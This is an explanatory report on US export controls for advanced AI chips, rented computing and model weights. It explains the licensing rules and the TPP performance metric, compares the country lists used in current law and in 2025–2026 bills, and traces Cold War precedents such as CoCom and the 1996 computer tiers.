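# US AI export controls on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran: which countries and users they restrict

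## How US export controls reach AI chips, computing and models

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may have them afterwards. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to artificial intelligence, mainly by limiting sales of the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. China is the main target, but the rules, and the bills that would tighten them, usually name several other countries as well, most often Russia, North Korea and Iran. Since January 2026 US officials have been willing to consider allowing sales to China of some chips that they still refuse by default to the other three.

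US export controls on AI chips, computing and models are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Most weapons fall under a separate State Department regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Its power comes from Congress, which has constitutional authority to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has passed four broad statutes on dual-use exports since 1949 (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The current one, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets BIS change a rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, which helps explain why chip policy has changed direction so quickly.

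Some official texts from late 2026 use "super intelligence" or "SI" where older ones use "AI". The White House announced the change in September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has adopted the new term, and its notice of a November 2026 rule refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", meaning the same kind of equipment as before.

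### Licenses

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. It covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and a false statement in the application voids the license. Much trade needs no license. License exceptions in the EAR are standing permissions that let exporters carry out some of the remaining transactions without applying.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR, defines the movements that can require a license. Shipping an AI server from California to a data center in Singapore is an export. If the operator later ships it to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to a company across town or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end use or end user (the person or organization that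 finally receives and uses the item) within one foreign country. A server that only passes through Singapore on its way to Shanghai counts as an export to China.

Sharing technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip technology to a colleague on a work visa, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

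The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the license, but the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. Under BIS's *Part 750*, a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an operating committee. Appeals go to an advisory committee, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce. A department head who still disagrees can appeal to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting time spent on some steps, such as checking the buyer's reliability.

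Published review policies affect how likely officials are to approve a license application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they start without that presumption. Exporters still need a license under either policy, so a headline that Washington has "allowed" a chip to be sold to China may mean only that applications now have a chance of approval.

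### Four questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (It adds a fifth, what else the recipient does, which mostly concerns support for weapons projects.)

Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips are in class 3A090, and computers built around them are in 4A090. Items that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and usually need no license. For most countries, a chart shows which reasons for control apply to each destination. The chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which are covered by separate embargo provisions. Restrictions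 on recipients cover companies and people that the Bureau of Industry and Security has listed by name and, for AI chips, companies headquartered in certain countries, wherever they operate. The intended use can also trigger a license requirement for an item that would otherwise not need one, such as a component for a supercomputer in China.

License review for a chip depends on where it ships from, where it is going and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a shipment of the Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip, from the United States to a company in Shanghai gets case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. If the same company wants the chip for its subsidiary in Singapore, the presumption of denial applies because the parent is headquartered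 in China. The presumption also applies if the chip ships to Shanghai directly from a factory in Taiwan, because the easier policy covers only exports from the United States. Buyers in Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang face the presumption of denial regardless of the route.

### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS needs a number. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP):

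TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic arithmetic of a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. The result is therefore the datasheet's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

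NVIDIA lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A footnote in AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024) marks this figure "with sparsity", meaning that the chip skips zeros in suitably prepared data. TPP uses the dense rate, which excludes this shortcut. The datasheet for the older H100, reproduced in Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, gives the same 8-bit figure and puts the dense rate at half of it. The H200 therefore performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, and its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

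Two checks support the result. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long. The January 2026 rule also names the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with 15,832 but not with the 31,664 that the sparse figure would give.

The thresholds date from October 2023. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the main category covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", roughly TPP per square millimeter of chip, reaches 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could combine many small chips to match one controlled chip. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, BIS adds up the TPP of every chip in a shipment or cluster, so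 a thousand H200s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million.

TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance, but fast processors sit idle when memory can't supply data quickly enough. The January 2026 rule therefore also caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200, at 4,800, is under the cap. The choice of measure can determine whether a chip is restricted. Khawam notes that the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall under the US thresholds, is probably below the processing limits in one 2026 bill but may exceed the bill's memory limits.

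### Chips made outside the United States

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but foreign manufacturers make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. Controls limited to exports from the United States would not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The EAR therefore include the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

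The version for AI chips, in section 734.9(h), applies to foreign-made chips in listed advanced classes. Such a chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as controlled design software. It is also subject to the EAR if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, such as a testing machine, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. This second condition is broader because it can cover a chip that contains no American parts and that no American designed.

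Under a separate "de minimis" test, a foreign-made product generally comes under the EAR if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed destinations. The direct product rule has no minimum for US content.

The direct product rules differ by country. The April 2026 text of Part 734 contains one for Russia and Belarus that covers everything on the Commerce Control List and more, and one for Iran that covers most of the list's categories. A rule on supercomputers concerns only China and Macau. The advanced chip rule covers a narrow range of items but applies to destinations worldwide. Jurisdiction gives BIS the power to require a license, but whether a given sale needs one depends on the answers to the four questions.

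### Owning chips, renting them, using a model

A company can gain access to advanced AI by owning chips, renting computing power or using a finished model. Export law was designed for the first of these. A company that owns chips can train new models and run existing ones, and the seller has little control over how the chips are used once they are installed. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who warned in an analysis that buyers can redirect chips once the chips are inside China.

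Renting, or remote access, means using chips over a network without possessing them. A developer in Shenzhen might train a model on servers in Malaysia that a Malaysian company owns. The developer gets the computing power, but no chip has gone to China, and the definitions of export, reexport and transfer all depend on someone shipping an item, releasing it or putting it to a new use. BIS has therefore regulated the hardware used to provide the service. Its November 2026 rule requires a license for chips that the supplier knows will serve restricted customers on a large scale.

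"Access" to a model can mean two things. A customer may send questions to a model on the developer's servers and get back only the answers. Or the customer may hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run it on any suitable machine indefinitely. Weights are a file, so they are easy to copy. The EAR generally do not cover software that its maker has posted for anyone to download, and the control that BIS created in 2025 for some unpublished weights no longer applies.

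Chips, rented computing and models are partial substitutes. A developer that cannot buy chips may rent them, and a company that only wants a capable assistant may need neither if it can subscribe to someone else's model. The list of countries barred from one kind of access is therefore a poor guide to which countries are barred from the others.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, along with a control on items for Chinese supercomputers, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them and set the present TPP thresholds. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced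 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also reversed its policy toward China more than once that year. It said in April that it would ban sales of the H20, allowed them a few months later, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200. The rule of January 15, 2026 implemented the H200 decision by moving such chips to case-by-case review. On November 19, 2026, BIS issued its rule on remote access, which also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains.

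The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious attempt so far to sort countries by how much AI they would be allowed to have. Commentators described it as having three tiers. The first tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan, which could buy chips with few limits. The third was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, for which the presumption of denial remained. All other countries, from India to Switzerland and Poland, were in the middle tier. They needed licenses above certain quantities, and each had a general ceiling of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. Data center operators that BIS had vetted had further routes to obtain chips.

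The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but most companies had until May 15 to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The middle tier drew much of the anger because it put caps on friendly countries to stop chips leaking to hostile ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that BIS gave up enforcing the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rescission left one important part in place, the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips.

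## Which countries count as adversaries

US law has no single list of adversaries. Congress and the agencies have tended to write a new list whenever they needed one, under labels such as "covered nation", "foreign adversary" and "country of concern" (a country that a given law or bill names as restricted). The bottom tier of the Diffusion Rule held more than twenty countries, while the main AI bills in Congress name between two and six. China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are on nearly all of these lists. The lists differ mostly on which other countries they include, and many of those differences stem from the purpose each list was first written for.

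### Lists in existing law

The practice of naming the four states together owes much to a 2018 law that barred the Pentagon from buying certain magnets and tungsten from "covered nations", defined as North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. The definition, now in section 4872 of title 10 of the US Code, gives no criterion for inclusion. The section's heading refers to "non-allied foreign nations", but most countries have no alliance with the United States and only four are on the list. Adding or removing a country takes an act of Congress.

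Later laws borrowed the definition. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban takes its list of adversary countries from section 4872. The fiscal 2026 defense act also uses the term "covered nations". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, it bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from those countries, including the same four, and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer. Adding a fifth country to section 4872 would not necessarily add it to the laws that borrowed the definition. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute citing another by section number normally adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute was enacted.

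The Commerce Department keeps a separate list of "foreign adversaries" in its regulations, at 15 CFR 791.4. In 2025 it had six entries: China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro". To be listed, a government or person must have shown a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US national security or to the safety of Americans. The Secretary of Commerce drew up the list to carry out a 2019 executive order on foreign telecommunications and computing equipment. The secretary can amend it after consulting other agencies, and changes take effect without a comment period, as soon as the Federal Register publishes them.

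The Justice Department's bulk data rule, which restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data, took effect in April 2025. It covers the same six adversaries as the Commerce list, except that it includes Venezuela as a country rather than only Maduro. To be listed, a country must meet the hostility standard and also pose a significant risk of exploiting the data against the United States. Few of the other lists have a criterion like the second, which is specific to what the rule protects. The attorney general can change the list if the Secretaries of State and Commerce agree.

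The outbound investment rules, which limit American investment in sensitive foreign technology, at first covered only China, which President Biden named in a 2023 executive order. Congress then put the list of countries into law through the COINS Act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense act, according to White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes*. Mondaq's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule* reports that the COINS Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the Maduro regime". The act also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, which already included AI. Because a statute now names the countries, a president can no longer drop one simply by amending the order.

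### Country groups in the export rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) sort countries into lettered groups, which BIS uses to decide where exporters need licenses and which license exceptions they may use. Being in a group does not in itself mean that the US considers a country an enemy. The parts of Group D that matter for AI chips are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). China is in all three.

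In 2023 BIS required licenses for advanced chips going to countries in any of the three groups, partly because it feared that permitted buyers would pass chips on to forbidden ones. BIS may therefore want to check shipments to a country that is not an adversary. In 2025, D:1 included Kazakhstan and Armenia, and D:4 included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Israel was exempt from the chip requirement because it was also in one of the groups for friendlier countries. The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in arms-embargoed countries and requires licenses for five more countries.

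BIS amends D:1 and D:4 itself by publishing a rule, but it copies D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes. Under a note in the regulations, the State Department's version controls if the two differ, so in practice the State Department decides which countries are in D:5. Some of the embargoes began in the United Nations Security Council, where China and Russia have votes and vetoes. China and Russia have therefore helped to put other countries into the group that American lawmakers now use as a pool of potential adversaries.

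Group E has the clearest tests. It covers countries whose governments the Secretary of State has found to have repeatedly supported international terrorism, and countries under a unilateral US embargo. In 2025 its members were Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. China and Russia were not in it. To end a terrorism designation, the president must report to Congress either that the country's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, or, 45 days in advance, that its government has not supported terrorism for six months and has promised not to. President Biden moved to take Cuba off the terrorism list on January 14, 2025, but President Trump reversed the decision six days later. Cuba would have stayed in Group E anyway because of the embargo, which Congress wrote into law in 1996.

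### The AI bills

Two of the AI bills introduced in 2025 cover only China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The SAFE CHIPS Act would hold chip exports to these countries at existing levels for 30 months, and the No Adversarial AI Act would keep their AI systems out of federal agencies.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say in chip licenses, originally had a longer list of adversaries. The House text that the U.S. Congress published in December 2025 names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* gives the same six. The list has the same entries as the Commerce Department's "foreign adversary" list, including the special treatment of Maduro, which suggests that the drafters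 took it from there. Under the House definition, Congress would have had to pass another law to add a country.

The U.S. Senate's April version of the bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), drops Venezuela, keeps the other five countries and lets the Secretary of State designate any other country in D:5 by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. In June the House sponsor, Brian Mast, adopted the same definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the annual defense bill.

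Under this clause, the secretary can designate any eligible country without finding hostility, military threat or diversion. The eligible countries are those in D:5, the group under US arms embargoes, "as published on January 1, 2026". The secretary therefore could not add a country that the United States first embargoed in 2027, but could still add one that left D:5 that year. The secretary also can't take any of the five named countries off the list, however much relations improve.

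Mast's amendment also contains a second, wider list of countries. The amendment would let approved American companies send chips they own and control to data centers abroad without some of the usual licenses, but not to Macau, Hong Kong or any country in D:5. The exemption would therefore exclude Haiti, which is in D:5 but is not a "country of concern" under the amendment.

Much of the amendment's text around the five named countries is about China. The amendment requires a strategy for winning the AI race that must cover the consequences of China winning it, along with estimates of China's chip production. It also requires a yearly report on the Chinese military's use of AI, but nothing comparable on Cuba or North Korea. Licenses must be reported in extra detail for any country with a policy of "military-civil fusion" or a law that makes people assist its security services. "Military-civil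 fusion" is the usual name for a Chinese policy, though the clause could apply to other countries with similar laws.

The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, uses nearly the same definition but leaves out Cuba. Its text appears in another U.S. House of Representatives *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Michael Baumgartner of Washington. It names the four states and gives the Secretary of State the same power to add countries from D:5. Cuba's lack of an advanced chip industry probably doesn't explain its omission, since North Korea lacks one too. The whole provision, including the list, would expire after five years.

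The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, has the shortest list, naming only China (again with Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. The bill addresses distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. To be added, a third country must be in D:5 as of January 1, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce must designate it, and BIS must have identified it in an assessment of unauthorized distillation of American models. The assessment must determine, among other things, which countries the attacks came from. The decision therefore draws on evidence about distillation, whereas AI OVERWATCH requires only an embargo and a notice.

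The BLADE Act's country list leaves out Iran and North Korea, but this matters less because the bill also covers any foreign person who carries out a distillation attack, wherever they are. A North Korean group caught distilling an American model would be covered without any change to the list. A company in Tehran that had not carried out such an attack would be covered only if it was acting for a Chinese or Russian entity.

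### The negotiated defense bill

By July 2026, senators planned to add AI OVERWATCH, the MATCH Act and a chip-tracking bill to the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report posted on his website. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, confirms that the text includes all three and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

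The list appears to have changed again. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reports that the bill would make the Commerce Department refuse every license to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in "countries of concern", which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, gives these five as examples, so Cuba may still be on the list. None of the AI OVERWATCH texts of December, April and June named Belarus. Either the negotiators added it by name or they replaced the short list with a broader definition, such as all of D:5. A broader definition would be a much bigger change, because it would add more than a dozen countries that had not been part of the debate.

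The table compares the lists, using 2025 membership for the existing regulations. "By designation" marks a country that a bill doesn't name but a cabinet secretary could add from D:5.

| Law, rule or bill | China | Russia | North Korea | Iran | Cuba | Venezuela | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Covered nation", 10 U.S.C. 4872 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Foreign adversary", 15 CFR 791.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maduro only | No |
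| Justice Department data rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outbound investment law (COINS Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under Maduro | No |
| Country Group D:5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Country Group E | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SAFE CHIPS Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
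| AI OVERWATCH, House, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under Maduro | No |
| AI OVERWATCH, Senate, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By designation | By designation |
| MATCH Act, June 2026 amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By designation | By designation | By designation |
| BLADE Act | Yes | Yes | By designation | By designation | By designation | By designation | By designation |
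| Negotiated defense bill, as RIA Novosti reports it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

### Borderline cases

Hong Kong and Macau are mainly a drafting problem. Both belong to China, but they have their own customs territories, and US law long treated them separately. BIS stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020, after President Trump determined that it was no longer autonomous enough to deserve different treatment, and "China" now includes it under the EAR. Macau still has its own entry and is not in D:5, which is why BIS's chip rules refer to "Macau or" a D:5 country. A bill that relied on D:5 alone would not cover Macau, which is a short bridge away from the Chinese city of Zhuhai. Section 4872 mentions neither territory, though a court would probably read it to include them, since both are legally part of the People's Republic.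 Three newer bills, AI OVERWATCH, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act, avoid both problems by including Hong Kong and Macau in their definitions of China.

Cuba meets almost every criterion except being a serious competitor in AI, which seems the most relevant one here. The United States has labeled its government hostile and a supporter of terrorism, and maintains both an arms embargo and a general trade embargo against it. AI OVERWATCH includes Cuba, which makes sense if the aim is to list hostile governments, but the MATCH and BLADE Acts leave it out, which makes more sense if the aim is to keep rivals from catching up in AI. The choice would affect very few chip sales because of the trade embargo.

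Venezuela is the hardest case to define. The Commerce Department lists Nicolás Maduro, the Justice Department lists Venezuela, and the House bill of December 2025 lists Venezuela for as long as Maduro's regime governs it. The same condition became law in the COINS Act about two weeks before US forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with much of the old government in place.

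The House bill's definition covers Venezuela while it is "under the regime of" Maduro, so the restriction can end without a new law when the regime does. But the definition doesn't make any official responsible for deciding when that has happened, so exporters have to guess whether Venezuela is still covered. The Justice Department named the country outright, which avoids the guesswork but keeps the restriction in place until the attorney general lifts it. By April the Senate drafters had left Venezuela out, but it was still in D:5 on the date their bill uses, so a Secretary of State could add it back with a single notice.

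A country can be an export risk without being listed as an adversary, and Belarus is an example. Russia used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine in 2022, and BIS has since largely controlled exports to the two countries together, including through a shared direct product rule. Belarus's close trade ties with Russia make diversion an obvious worry. Yet the Commerce, Justice and outbound investment lists all omit it. That is defensible if the test is conduct hostile to the United States, since Belarus is a smaller player than Russia. But if a chip list covers Russia and not Belarus, preventing diversion through Belarus is left to other rules. Adding Belarus to the defense bill would be easy to justify as a way to prevent diversion, but harder to justify as a judgment about who is ahead in AI.

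Some D:5 countries are not strategic rivals of the United States. Haiti is under an arms embargo because of its gangs, and the Central African Republic is in D:5 because of its civil war. Iraq is also in the group, although the United States has spent years arming and training its army. An arms embargo is a reasonable sign that weapons might end up in the wrong hands, but it is a poor guide to whether a country could train an advanced AI model or would pass chips to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act seems to reflect this, since it uses D:5 as a pool to choose from instead of listing the whole group.

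Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not in D:5, so the Secretary of State could not designate either of them under AI OVERWATCH, no matter how many chips reached China through their ports. BIS can still use its own country groups and rules to require licenses for chips going there, without labeling either country an adversary.

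## Earlier export controls that sorted countries into lists

The United States has sorted foreign buyers of computers and software by country since early in the Cold War, and it has seldom given all unfriendly countries the same terms for long. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the Western allies ran a joint embargo, restricted China more than the Soviet Union in the 1950s and less by 1980. US computer rules in 1996 and encryption rules in 2000 both put China and Russia in one group and Iran and North Korea in a stricter one.

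### CoCom and the "China differential"

CoCom was founded in 1949 and met in Paris. By the end of the 1980s it had 17 members, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most of Western Europe. They kept a common list of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, that the committee could stop a member's export. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one member's objection was enough to block a sale.

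After China entered the Korean War, the allies adopted a longer list of restricted exports for China than for the Soviet Union, and in 1952 they set up a separate committee, CHINCOM, to run it. The gap between the two lists became known as the "China differential". The United States went further and banned nearly all its trade with China.

Britain, Japan, France and West Germany soon led allied opposition to the differential, mostly under pressure from their exporters, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957). These four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected on principle, arguing that the same criteria should apply to China as to the Soviet bloc in Europe. Japan asked Washington to consider freeing 111 items, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*, and then narrowed the request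 to 11 urgent ones. Governments also made growing use of exceptions, which let them ship embargoed goods case by case. Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* put the value of exceptions for China at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956.

Talks failed in May 1957. France proposed phasing out the differential within a year, while the United States offered to free many items in return for tighter control of the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support. Two weeks later a group of delegates drafted a compromise, which the United States and a majority of members accepted but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected. Britain then ended the differential on its own, as a minister confirmed to Parliament on June 4 (Hansard, 1957). The other allies also dropped it that year, but the United States kept its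 own embargo until 1971.

The CIA had expected that ending the allied controls would lower China's costs more than it would widen the range of goods China could buy. China had been paying extra to obtain restricted goods secretly, to bring in crude oil overland instead of on Western ships, and to buy rubber in more expensive markets that the allies didn't control. The agency estimated that relaxing the controls would let China import between $35 million and $190 million more a year. China's recorded imports from the non-communist world were $408 million in 1956. The top estimate included $75 million that depended on the United States lifting its own restrictions.

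By this estimate, the differential mostly raised prices rather than cutting off supply. It also had a structural weakness, because when suppliers restrict one country more than its trading partner, the partner can buy the goods and pass them on.

### From a second differential to easier terms

China's nuclear tests led CoCom to bring back the differential. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025), a study based on archives in several countries, dates its return to 1969. CoCom halted licensing to China for 42 items while simplifying it for the Soviet Union. By March 1975, members had removed every item except computers from the differential.

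The State Department concluded in 1972 that the differential hurt American companies more than their competitors, because the most advanced products were often American and the embargo restricted those first. President Nixon ended the US version for computers in 1974. For the next five years, the US government tried to treat China and the Soviet Union alike, which officials called an "even-handed" policy.

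Even when it treated China and the Soviet Union equally, the US government had to judge individual machines. In 1975 it refused to let the American manufacturer Burroughs sell China a B-7700 computer, although the company argued that the machine was no more powerful than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Deng Xiaoping that neither country could buy a computer capable of ten million operations per second. But in 1976 the US government approved the sale to China of a Cyber 172, through a French subsidiary of the American company Control Data. Gong describes it as about as sophisticated as the B-7700. The buyer wanted it only to process seismic data for offshore oil exploration, whereas the B-7700 had many possible uses. China had refused on-site inspections, so Control Data offered a technician who would stay for eighteen months with limited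 access to the machine.

As relations with Moscow worsened in 1979, the Carter administration stopped treating China and the Soviet Union alike and began approving technology for China that it would still refuse the Soviet Union. This policy became known as the "China tilt". After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, CoCom's members agreed to favor China too. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands wanted only China to get the favorable terms. Computers made up 22 percent of the export licenses that the Commerce Department processed for China in 1979 and 41 percent in 1981. In 1982 the United States and Japan agreed to approve the export to China of two mainframes, one from each country, that Gong says were advanced enough to help nuclear development.

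China was still building nuclear weapons, but Washington now considered another adversary more pressing. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was unsure how long the new alignment would last, and its *Technology Transfer to China* (1987) warned of "great uncertainty over China's future course".

CoCom's members also argued over which government should apply to export a computer. In 1978, when the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM computer for a Chinese factory, Japan objected that the main parts came from outside the United States and that IBM Japan had assembled them. The United States withdrew the request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States now claims authority over many foreign-made chips, whether or not the manufacturing country agrees.

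Countries that agreed on a control list didn't always enforce it. In October 1980 the KGB told a Japanese trading company in Moscow that it wanted a robot for making large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, later sold the Soviet Union machine tools that worked with numerical controllers from Kongsberg, a Norwegian company. The tools could cut quieter propellers for submarines. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom and had agreed not to allow such sales. Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company, exposed the scheme. Japan prosecuted two senior executives, and the case strained its relations with the United States.

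CoCom is most relevant to AI controls that need allied support. A stricter list for one country lasts only while the other suppliers think the country deserves it, and in 1957 they did not. The comparison is weaker for AI chips, because most of the leading ones are American designs, whereas several allies made competitive mainframes in the 1970s. The United States can also change its chip controls without the unanimous vote that CoCom required, as it did when it reversed its policy on the H20 in 2025. This makes its policy quicker to change and less predictable.

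### The four computer tiers

CoCom closed in March 1994, and by then ordinary business computers were approaching the speed of older supercomputers. President Clinton announced new US controls in October 1995. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, put them into force in January 1996. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) assigned every country to one of four tiers. The controls measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), an early forerunner of total processing performance (TPP).

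| Tier | Examples | What sellers could export without an individual license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Any computer |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost nothing |

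China and Russia faced the same limits, while Iran and North Korea faced a near-total ban because the State Department had listed them as state sponsors of terrorism. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, put all four in its bottom tier.

Relations with the United States were only one of six criteria that officials used to sort countries into tiers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). This was an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. The other criteria were a country's weapons programs, its membership in nonproliferation agreements, its own export controls, any UN sanctions against it and its licensing history. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that some countries were in Tier 3 because of their region, which helps explain why Israel had the same limits as Russia.

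The evidence for the speed limits was weaker. Officials relied mainly on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of 7,000 soon would be. GAO found no data to support either conclusion. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000, within the range the study had found uncontrollable.

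The government had also not assessed what each country could do with faster computers. The Department of Energy did so for nuclear weapons in June 1998, more than two years after the rules took effect. It found that faster computers would help China's program most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. Russia, which was in the same tier as China, had less to gain because it already had so much test data. A new nuclear state could probably build only simple weapons, for which personal computers were enough.

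### Civilian and military buyers

Applying the two limits in Tier 3 required telling civilian buyers from military ones, which the government left mostly to exporters. The number of computer licenses it issued fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses.

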